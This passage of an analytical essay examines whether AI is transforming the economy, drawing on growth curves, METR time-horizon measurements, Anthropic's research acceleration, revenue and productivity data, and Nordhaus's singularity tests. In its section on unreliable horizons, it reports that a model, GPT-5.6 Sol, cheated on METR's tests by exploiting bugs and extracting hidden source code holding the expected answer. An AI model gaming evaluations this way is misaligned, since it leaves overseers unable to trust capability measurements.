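Most of Shumer's critics agreed with more of his essay than their titles suggest. *Living in the Petri Dish of the Future* (2026) accepts that other professions will follow programming. Weeks, in *Fact checking AI claims*, calls the comparison with February 2020 "fundamentally wrong" but agrees that AI is improving fast. Siegler, in *Love It If We Made It*, thinks the essay is a pretty good overview for the general reader. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, agree that the era is transformative but complain that comparing AI to a pandemic spreads fear and encourages lawmakers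 to restrict AI. They may be right about the fear, but that doesn't make Shumer's forecast less likely to come true.

### Why steady doubling surprises people

The COVID comparison is appealing partly because case numbers grew exponentially, and people tend to underestimate how large something will become if it keeps growing by the same proportion. This tendency is called exponential-growth bias.

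Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975), in *Misperception of exponential growth*, asked people to continue series of numbers by intuition. In one, a pollution index rose over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so five years later the index should be about 22,000. In tests like this, it was not unusual for two thirds of people to give an answer less than a tenth of the correct one. People who dealt with growth processes every day did no better, and explaining exponential growth beforehand didn't help.

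In three studies run in the United States in late March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020, *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth*) found that Americans tended to see the exponential growth in cases as a straight line. This time a warning did have an effect. People told to avoid this bias gave higher estimates of the virus's growth and were more willing to support social distancing. But a warning that raises everyone's estimates is useful only if the growth continues.

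Suppose that something is at 1% of the level at which it would matter, and doubles every four months. It reaches 8% of that level after a year, half after about 23 months, and the full level after about 27 months. Someone who assumed after the first year that it would keep growing by seven percentage points a year would expect to wait another 13 years, but the real wait would be about 15 months.

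This is the best case for acting before a change looks large, but it assumes that the doubling continues. Coogan objects that COVID cases could not grow exponentially for ever, because the virus would run out of people to infect. Growth with a ceiling often follows an S-shaped logistic curve:

y = K / (1 + (K/s − 1) × 2^(−t/d))

Here y is the amount at time t, s is the starting amount, K is the ceiling, and d is the doubling time while y is far below the ceiling. The proportional growth rate is the exponential rate multiplied by 1 − y/K, so it is 99% of the exponential rate when y is at 1% of the ceiling and 50% when y is at half the ceiling.

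The table shows three quantities that start at 1% of the level that matters, with an initial doubling time of four months. One has no ceiling, one has a ceiling at twice that level, and one has a ceiling at a fifth of it.

| Month | No ceiling | Ceiling at 200% | Ceiling at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.9% |
| 8 | 4.0% | 3.9% | 3.5% |
| 12 | 8.0% | 7.7% | 5.9% |
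| 20 | 32% | 28% | 13% |
| 28 | 128% | 78% | 17% |

For the first few months, a small measurement error would hide the difference between the three quantities. But the first passes the level that matters after 27 months, the second after 31, and the third never does. Someone can't tell which curve they are on from the early figures alone, and also needs to know what would stop the growth.

So knowing that a curve will eventually flatten is little comfort. In February 2020 a sceptic could have correctly predicted that infections would level off and still have been unprepared for the pandemic, because infections could rise far beyond what hospitals could handle before levelling off. Curves can also flatten early, as when Google's driverless test cars improved quickly for a year and then hardly at all. Coogan expects AI to change society through a series of S-curves with bottlenecks between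 them. If each new curve starts before the last one flattens, the total can keep growing exponentially for a long time, much as high-pressure steam engines took over from Watt's.

### No fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about the dangers of AI, drew a lesson about timing from the Wrights and Fermi in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). The essay is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. It begins with an experiment, published in 1968, in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Three quarters of the students who were alone reported the smoke. When three students sat together, someone reported it in three of the eight groups. When a student sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, only a tenth of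 students reported it.

Yudkowsky's argument has three premises.

1. People who see a doubtful sign of danger look at one another and wait.
2. A fire alarm gets them to leave because each person knows that the others have heard it too and will not think it silly to react.
3. Signs that a major technology is close are always open to dispute, even among the people building it.

He concludes that no event will make everyone agree that AGI is near, and that anyone waiting for one will wait until it is too late.

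The second premise is a good observation. Most fire alarms are false, so an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but people respond to it more readily. In Kuran's terms, an alarm lowers everyone's threshold at once.

The historical evidence for the third premise is thinner. Yudkowsky reports that Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and that in 1939 Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. Wilbur told his story in a self-deprecating speech in France in 1908, recalling a disappointing season with gliders. Fermi's figure depends on Szilard's much later recollection. Both examples are also famous because the technology soon arrived. A forecast in 1955 that fusion power was fifty years away would have been too optimistic, but people don't cite such forecasts when arguing that experts are slow to see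 what is coming.

Both histories also include something close to a fire alarm. Physicists accepted fission within days, and Wilbur's flight of under two minutes at Le Mans ended most doubts about the aeroplane. Yudkowsky could reply that the aeroplane had existed for almost five years by then, and that with AGI such a delay might be fatal. He may be right, but the history of flight isn't evidence of how dangerous AGI would be.

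He also describes asking a panel of prominent AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, one named a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to. Programs scored about 90% in 2019, slightly too late to prove the forecast wrong. The question is useful to ask anyone who says AGI is decades away, because their answer can be proved wrong within a short time.

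Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, replied in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021). She agrees that people hide their fear to avoid embarrassment, which she calls "fear shame", but doubts that they usually need an alarm before they act together. For example, governments began to act on climate change after years of slowly growing, disputed evidence. People can also make it more respectable to worry. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives, including Altman, signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, though it didn't bring agreement about what to do. Yudkowsky is probably right that no sign will convince everyone, but societies often act while some people still disagree.

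### Decades, as with electricity

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue from history that AI's economic effects will take decades, even if the models improve quickly. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal, which allows for large effects. In their view, a new method changes the economy only after people have turned it into products, organisations have adopted those products, and workers have reorganised around them. These steps go only as fast as people and institutions can change, which took about forty years for electric power in factories. They think AI faces the same limits, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

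The argument is strong against inferring economic change directly from test scores, but weaker when it extends the history of electricity to AI. Factory owners were slow to change partly because the full benefit of motors required a new building, but a firm can start using a new AI model the same day. AI might also do some of the reorganising itself, which a motor couldn't. But software can't by itself change who is legally responsible for a mistake or how long a hospital takes to trust a new procedure. We can't tell from the history of electric motors which of these effects will be larger.

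An average delay of decades can also hide rapid change for particular workers. Hand-loom weavers lost most of their pay between 1805 and 1830, when steam added almost nothing to national productivity. So Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about the economy while Shumer was right about programmers.

They restated their view in a guide to the essay in September 2025, emphasising that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. They argued that AI has its effects when people use it, not when a laboratory develops it, and that many of its limits lie outside the system, so even an AI that improved its own design could not remove them by itself. That November they published a joint statement with the *AI 2027* forecasters, whose scenario has AI becoming superhuman within a few years. Both sides agreed that AI would stay a normal technology until strong AGI existed, and that such a system would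 not be normal if people built and deployed it soon.

They therefore disagree largely about whether such a system is coming soon, and the history of the electric motor doesn't help answer that question. A Carnegie Endowment paper on AI and jobs divides the debate similarly. It places Narayanan and Kapoor among "the patient" and Altman among "the alarmed". One of the two questions it uses to separate the camps is when AI will complete many work tasks reliably.

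### Doubts about the analogies

The historian Adam Tooze distrusts such comparisons in general. In *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization* (2026), he argues that people who feel uncertain turn to history and usually settle on a story with a reassuring ending. For instance, they compare the AI race to the nuclear arms race because the world survived it. He thinks this leads people to underestimate how new and dangerous their situation is.

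Schlott (2026) uses history to reassure readers in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, whose headline adds that history "reminds us that tech makes lives better, not worse". But Shumer chose a pandemic that killed millions, and Yudkowsky chose cases in which even the inventors were taken by surprise. Analogies can alarm people as easily as console them, depending on the case a writer picks, and most writers seem to have chosen their conclusion before their case.

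Tooze himself compares AI with the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. He argues that AI is different because private greed and risky borrowing are driving it, and he repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash. This is a good use of an analogy because it identifies a specific difference and its consequence, that AI would be harder to stop. Mint's *The end of history as a guide* goes further and argues that AI is so sharp a break that the past is becoming less useful as a guide, but judging how sharp a break is requires comparing it with earlier ones.

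A different objection is that people who call AI a revolution are usually selling it. *The AI 'Revolution' is Not a People's Revolution* (Galanos, Duarte and Martins, 2026) uses the example of a May 2026 essay by Tony Blair, the former British prime minister. Blair used "revolution" or a related word at least seven times, and saw no point in debating whether the change was good or bad. His institute has received £250 million from Larry Ellison, the founder of Oracle, which is building data centres for AI. The paper argues that the word "revolution" makes choices about data, jobs and surveillance seem inevitable, so that anyone who hesitates seems backward.

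People selling AI would call it a revolution whether or not it was one, so their use of the word is weak evidence, though the claim may still be true. Critics of technological change have also used the word. Engels and Toynbee both wrote of an industrial revolution to describe what factories had done to workers.

Galanos and colleagues are more persuasive about the effects of calling something a revolution. The deputies of July 1789 helped turn an uprising into a revolution by declaring it a legitimate one. Blair wants to reorganise all of government around the technological revolution he expects. A government that followed his advice would help bring that revolution about, so his forecast could come true even if he made it without good evidence.

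## Measuring whether an AI transformation is under way

If AI is changing how people produce things, the change should appear first in tests of what AI models can do, then in the research of the companies that build them, later in what other firms buy, and last in national statistics. Test scores can rise without any transformation, because a model that passes tests may still be of little use. National statistics come much closer to measuring a transformation, but they move only once the change is well advanced.

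Altman's claim that a takeoff has started is narrower than the claim that AI is transforming the economy. It concerns AI speeding up its own development, which could go on for some time inside a few companies before it changed how anyone else worked.

### Time horizons

The best-known measure of what models can do comes from METR, the nonprofit whose figures Shumer cited. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR paid professionals with about five years' experience to do tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and timed them. It then had each model attempt every task six times and fitted a curve to the results, roughly of this form:

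chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, and b is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. H is the 50% time horizon, because the chance of success is one half when t equals H. If b is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% chance of completing a four-hour task, but its chance of success reaches 99% only on tasks of about ten minutes or less.

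The 16 hours in a 16-hour horizon are the time people need for a task, and models usually finish much faster. Such a horizon doesn't mean that the model could replace a professional for two days, because the people METR timed were new to each task, as a freelancer would be. Someone who already knew the project would have needed less time.

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The horizon has grown faster since then. The first five figures below are from METR's chart, as reported by Timothy Lee in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

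| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a work week |

The last figure comes from a new version of the test, published for METR on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that horizons now double about every 3.6 months.

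### Why long horizons are unreliable

METR needed the new version because the old one had too few long tasks to measure newer models. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes. Only five of the old version's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, according to *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* (The Decoder). Suppose a model can do exactly half of all tasks that long. If it were given five of them at random, there would be a 37.5% chance that it completed at least four or at most one, so luck alone could easily make it look far better or worse than it is.

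METR warned that time-horizon estimates above 16 hours were unreliable, but lower estimates were also uncertain. Its 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Timothy Lee points out that nobody could tell from that estimate whether progress had really sped up.

Models can also cheat on tests. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs in the test and, in one task, extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon was either 11.3 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating, and METR did not consider either figure reliable.

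In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin objects to the whole method. He argues that the sample of people was small and biased, and that the tasks are unlike real work because a computer can mark them and mistakes rarely have consequences. The bias in the sample affects the length of the horizons more than their trend. If every task takes people half as long as METR estimates, every horizon is twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time stays the same.

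The artificial tasks are a bigger problem, which METR has begun to study. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the new tasks, which require judgement. In one, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, said he was not surprised.

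Rising time horizons would be almost certain if AI were about to transform the economy, but they would also be quite likely if AI were improving only at work that a computer can mark. If the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.5, the likelihood ratio is 1.9, which would raise a 50% belief in a coming transformation to about 66%. A model that designed tests METR wanted to use would be stronger evidence, because it would be much less likely without a broader change.

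### Horizons on real work

The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks METR's chart has badly misled people. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published in November 2026, compares extrapolations from the chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. It concludes that the tasks AI can complete in practice are much shorter than those it can complete on tests, and that the gap is growing.

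The OpenAI data come from the company's report of that month, *Research acceleration*. It estimates how often coding agents (AI programs that carry out multi-step programming work) completed OpenAI researchers' tasks without help. The first two rows of the table are OpenAI's self-reported figures. The other two are rough estimates, calculated by putting the midpoint of each range of task lengths into the formula above.

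| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon on OpenAI's own work was therefore only about a twentieth of the work week that METR found for GPT-6 Astra. But it more than doubled in seven months, not much slower than METR's trend. The 80% horizon hardly changed, which supports Naam's claim of a growing gap, since he bases it on 80% success. Someone who looked only at 50% success would see rapid progress in the same data.

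The 80% estimates are especially uncertain because they apply to tasks much shorter than any in the table. OpenAI also warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give the models. The figures understate the models' improvement if researchers now try harder tasks, and overstate it if they have learned which tasks suit the models. Success also varied greatly by type of work, with agents completing 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

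### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research institute Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so that it can compare models that took different tests. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports ECI scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scores 170 on mathematics alone, but on software engineering alone it scores 164 to Fable 5.1's 167.

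An index point has no fixed meaning in hours or money, so the ECI is mainly useful for comparing rates of progress. Epoch finds that the best models have improved by about 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI calculates its own version of the index and finds a gain of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI's rate is about 17% faster, but the different models and dates could easily explain the gap.

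Steady growth in the index is poor evidence of a takeoff, in which progress should keep speeding up. But it is compatible with a slower transformation, since coal changed Britain without any sudden jump in its use.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has set a threshold for dangerous acceleration, the point at which AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August 2026 the company said it did not believe its models had reached this point. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company invited METR to check. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, the process Altman says has begun in larval form.) METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing researchers.

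METR reported on 5 November that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-defined tasks, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. In the main measurement, reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

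The speed-up depends partly on unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace. METR's figure is higher than an earlier estimate of 1.7, published with the model Haiku 5.5, because it includes newer, unreleased models.

METR is confident that Anthropic's present speed-up did not come from increasing its computing power more quickly. Its best guess is that AI causes about 80% of the speed-up. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders can't check the figure. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive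 and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster.

In informal polls, Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure, saying that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these polls very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little thought. METR (2026) had warned in its own survey earlier that year that people struggle to answer complicated quantitative questions accurately.

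Even an accurate 12 would not make the company 12 times as fast. If AI speeds up a fraction f of the work by a factor s and leaves the rest unchanged, Amdahl's law gives the overall speed-up:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

If f is one half and s is 12, the overall speed-up is 1.85, close to what METR measured. The match proves nothing, because nobody has published the true value of f, but the calculation shows how a large speed-up in individual jobs can become a modest one for a company. Anthropic has met this limit. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude produced so much code that human review became the bottleneck.

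Another self-reported figure is that Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. Using this figure and standard economic assumptions, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, concluded that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's effective output. He assumed that a line of code was worth as much as before and that the code was no longer than necessary, and some of his colleagues disagreed with him.

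METR's finding would be unlikely if AI were not helping Anthropic's research at all, but there are other explanations for part of it. The index covers work that a computer can mark, which is the kind of work models do best. Anthropic may also have progressed unusually slowly before October 2025. For instance, a company that went from 8 index points a year to 15 would have nearly doubled its pace while only catching up with the 14 points a year that Epoch finds for the best models. OpenAI's internal figures, which show little acceleration, make this explanation more plausible.

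METR is reasonably but not completely independent. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* says that it is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models. METR (2026) had already contradicted Anthropic in May, when it judged that the company had not adequately supported its claim that automated research posed very little risk of catastrophe. Anthropic was preparing to go public when the November report came out, and a finding of rapid progress may have both pleased investors and alarmed people worried about safety.

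Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold. Even so, working twice as fast is not in itself a takeoff, because the speedup could stop after that one doubling.

### Who has the ideas

A better sign of a takeoff would be AI that could improve AI without people. METR tests this directly by comparing what people and models achieve for the same money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR applied the test to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. In 82 steps, volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR estimated that each further 1% improvement cost about $2,500 of human work, most of it spent on ideas that failed.

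METR then gave six models up to $10,000 per attempt. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 achieved nothing that survived checking, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 cut the time by about 1% and 1.5%. METR defines a model's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the model and people do equally well. The highest was $3,300, and above that people achieved more for the same money. The human costs are very uncertain, and newer models such as GPT-6 Astra may do better.

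This measure would be very different if AI could take over its own development. If models could do research alone, a larger budget would not restore people's advantage. The figures for the earlier models of 2026 are therefore evidence against a takeoff at that time, though AI could still have been a very useful assistant.

According to iXBT, OpenAI's researchers also credited people with most of the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, although some who work on the first stage of training had developed ideas with the company's coding agent. One researcher said he was better than AI at choosing which ideas deserved attention, but wasn't at all confident that this would last.

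### What people use and pay for

In October OpenAI's median researcher used agents worth about $2,400 a day at the company's list prices, 62% more than in September. This measures an input to research rather than its output. OpenAI's survey of its researchers is more informative. They said they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep the best agents for three months, but the question was hypothetical, and they didn't have to choose which colleagues would go.

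Outside the AI companies, the programming site GitHub has the clearest record of AI use. The Next Web reports that by the middle of 2026 GitHub was handling 275 million commits, or saved changes to code, each week, and that Anthropic's Claude Code made 4.5% of the public ones. A programmer can make more commits without writing more useful software, so these counts would probably rise whether or not AI was transforming programming.

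Sales are stronger evidence because buyers have to spend money. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd compiled the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini. Revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and in the first months of 2026 it was growing fast enough to increase eightfold in a year.

Total sales growth can appear to accelerate like this even if neither company speeds up. Todd notes that OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. Anthropic's growing share raises the total's growth rate, as happens with any small, fast-growing sector. If one company starts with a tenth of all sales and grows tenfold a year while the other grows 3.5-fold, total growth rises from about fourfold in the first year to 6.6-fold in the third.

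Revenue could be growing this quickly because customers find AI useful, or because they are paying to find out whether it is, as American utilities did with nuclear reactors. Counting the firms that renew their contracts after measuring the results would help to tell these cases apart, much as Crocker's reports from finished factories did for electric motors.

### Productivity and jobs

American output per hour grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to preliminary Bureau of Labor Statistics figures reported in The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Quarterly rates fluctuate and are often revised. The Bureau had just raised its second-quarter figure from 1.4% to 2.1%. Growth over the year to the third quarter was 2.1%.

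Since the end of 2019, output per hour has grown by 2.2% a year, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. If the slower rate had continued, output per hour would now be nearly 5% lower. But the faster growth began three years before ChatGPT appeared, and growth over the latest year was no faster than the average since 2019. It was also well below the growth rate during the computer surge after 1995.

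The dispute over AI's share in recent growth is largely about what caused a similar rise the year before. In the third quarter of 2025, output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9%, though it was only 1.9% higher than a year earlier. *US Q3 productivity growth unrevised*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, said the quarter's growth was likely the result of a boom in AI spending. But it also gave other reasons. The economy added just 584,000 jobs in 2025, down from 2.0 million in 2024, and economists thought that trade and immigration policy had reduced both the demand for workers and the supply of them. Whatever the reason hours stop growing, output per hour rises if output continues to grow.

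Spending on AI can also raise output without AI making anyone more productive. A company that builds a data centre adds to national output even if nobody finds a good use for the computers in it. Gordon raised a similar doubt about the computer boom of the late 1990s. Figures for industries that use AI heavily but don't build it would be better evidence than the national total.

Growth figures for the whole economy therefore hardly distinguish between the two possibilities. One would expect growth of about 2% a year if AI were having no effect yet, but the J-curve also allows for it in the early years of a real transformation. A few years of growth above 3% would be much harder to explain without AI.

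Job figures show no mass replacement of workers either. In September 2026 American employers laid off about 1.6 million people, about the same as in August, while the number who quit rose to 3.4 million. People tend to quit when they expect to find other work. But a firm can use AI to avoid hiring without laying anyone off, and according to the Reuters report, uncertainty about staffing needs during heavy AI investment was already limiting hiring in 2025.

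### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus asked what national statistics should look like if growth were about to accelerate without limit. He uses "singularity" to mean that computing and AI improve so much that economic growth keeps speeding up. Whether this can happen depends on how easily information and machines can replace other inputs, above all human labour.

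A simple model shows why. Let K be capital, which includes computers and software, and let L be labour:

output = (½K^r + ½L^r)^(1/r)

The number r sets how easily capital replaces labour. Replacement is easy when r = ½ and hard when r = −1. In the table, labour stays at 1 while capital grows.

| Capital | Output if replacement is easy | Capital's share of income | Output if replacement is hard | Capital's share of income |
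|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 50% | 1.0 | 50% |
| 10 | 4.3 | 76% | 1.8 | 9% |
| 100 | 30 | 91% | 2.0 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 266 | 97% | 2.0 | 0.1% |

If it is hard to replace workers with machines, output never passes 2, however many machines people build, because there aren't enough workers to go with them. If it is easy, output eventually grows almost as fast as capital does. Owners can reinvest the extra output in more machines, so growth speeds up. Nearly all the income goes to capital, but wages also rise, because total output grows faster than labour's share of it falls.

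Nordhaus derived several predictions of this kind and compared them with American data. The table gives the six main ones.

| If a singularity is approaching | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | It was slowing |
| Capital's share of income rises towards 100% | It was rising slowly |
| Investment goods get cheaper relative to wages, faster and faster | The fall was not speeding up |
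| The stock of capital grows relative to output | It was not growing |
| Computers and software make up more and more of the capital stock | Their share was rising slowly |
| Wage growth speeds up | It was not speeding up |

The economist Robin Hanson notes in *Failed Singularity Model*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, that the data contradicted four of the six predictions. The two that held implied that growth would take a century or more to pass 20% a year. Hanson adds that, by the best estimates, capital doesn't replace labour easily enough for growth to take off at all. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near.

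His tests described the economy of 2015 better than they could predict a change in it. A technology that had barely reached the market could not have moved any of the six measures, so the results would have been the same whether AI was ten years away or a hundred. Past estimates of how easily machines replace workers are also based mainly on machines that couldn't write a report or a program. If AI can do such work, replacing workers may become easier, which would make those estimates out of date.

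Nordhaus published his data and code with the final version of the paper (Nordhaus, 2021), so anyone could repeat the tests. No one seems to have repeated all of them on recent data, but the latest official figures bear on three. Productivity has grown faster since 2019 than in the previous cycle, so that test would now show a weak pass. Labour's share of output fell to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, so the share going to capital and profits was the highest. Hourly pay after inflation rose by only 1.0% over the year, so wages still show no sign of accelerating.

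Labour's share of income is the most interesting of these figures because it should fall if capital replaces labour easily and rise if it doesn't. But it can also fall because firms with little competition raise their profits or because workers lose bargaining power, so the current low share is only weak evidence that machines are replacing labour. The share that doesn't go to labour, now 47%, would have to more than double to reach 100%.

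### How recent forecasts have done

People who followed AI closely in 2026 were often too cautious about test results. Early in the year *METR Time Horizons*, a post on an online forum, calculated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year and predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Tenfold a year means doubling every 3.6 months, the same rate reported in November. The forecast could still come true by the end of 2027, but growth did not slow in the first year.

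Mowshowitz points out that METR's team did not expect AI to speed up Anthropic's research substantially. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The lower end of METR's interval for the index is 1.5, although its more cautious overall judgement allows for 1.3.

Test designers have made the same mistake. Stanford's AI institute, HAI (2026), found that models reached the top scores within months on tests meant to stay difficult for years. Some of this progress may come from companies training models for the tests, but they could hardly have done so for the tasks that METR keeps private.

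Naam argues that forecasts of practical use have erred in the other direction, with the *AI 2027* scenario and extrapolations from METR's chart greatly overestimating what AI can do in real research. But Mowshowitz says that METR's finding puts Anthropic several months ahead of the same scenario's schedule. Both can be right, because Naam is comparing the length of tasks and Mowshowitz is comparing the speed of research.

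These forecasts are too few to give a rate, and people cite several of them because they turned out to be wrong. METR has at least made a new, checkable claim. It saw no major obstacle to further improvement in Anthropic's models over the following 12 months. It also said it had changed its mind about such obstacles several times during the study and was not confident in its answer.
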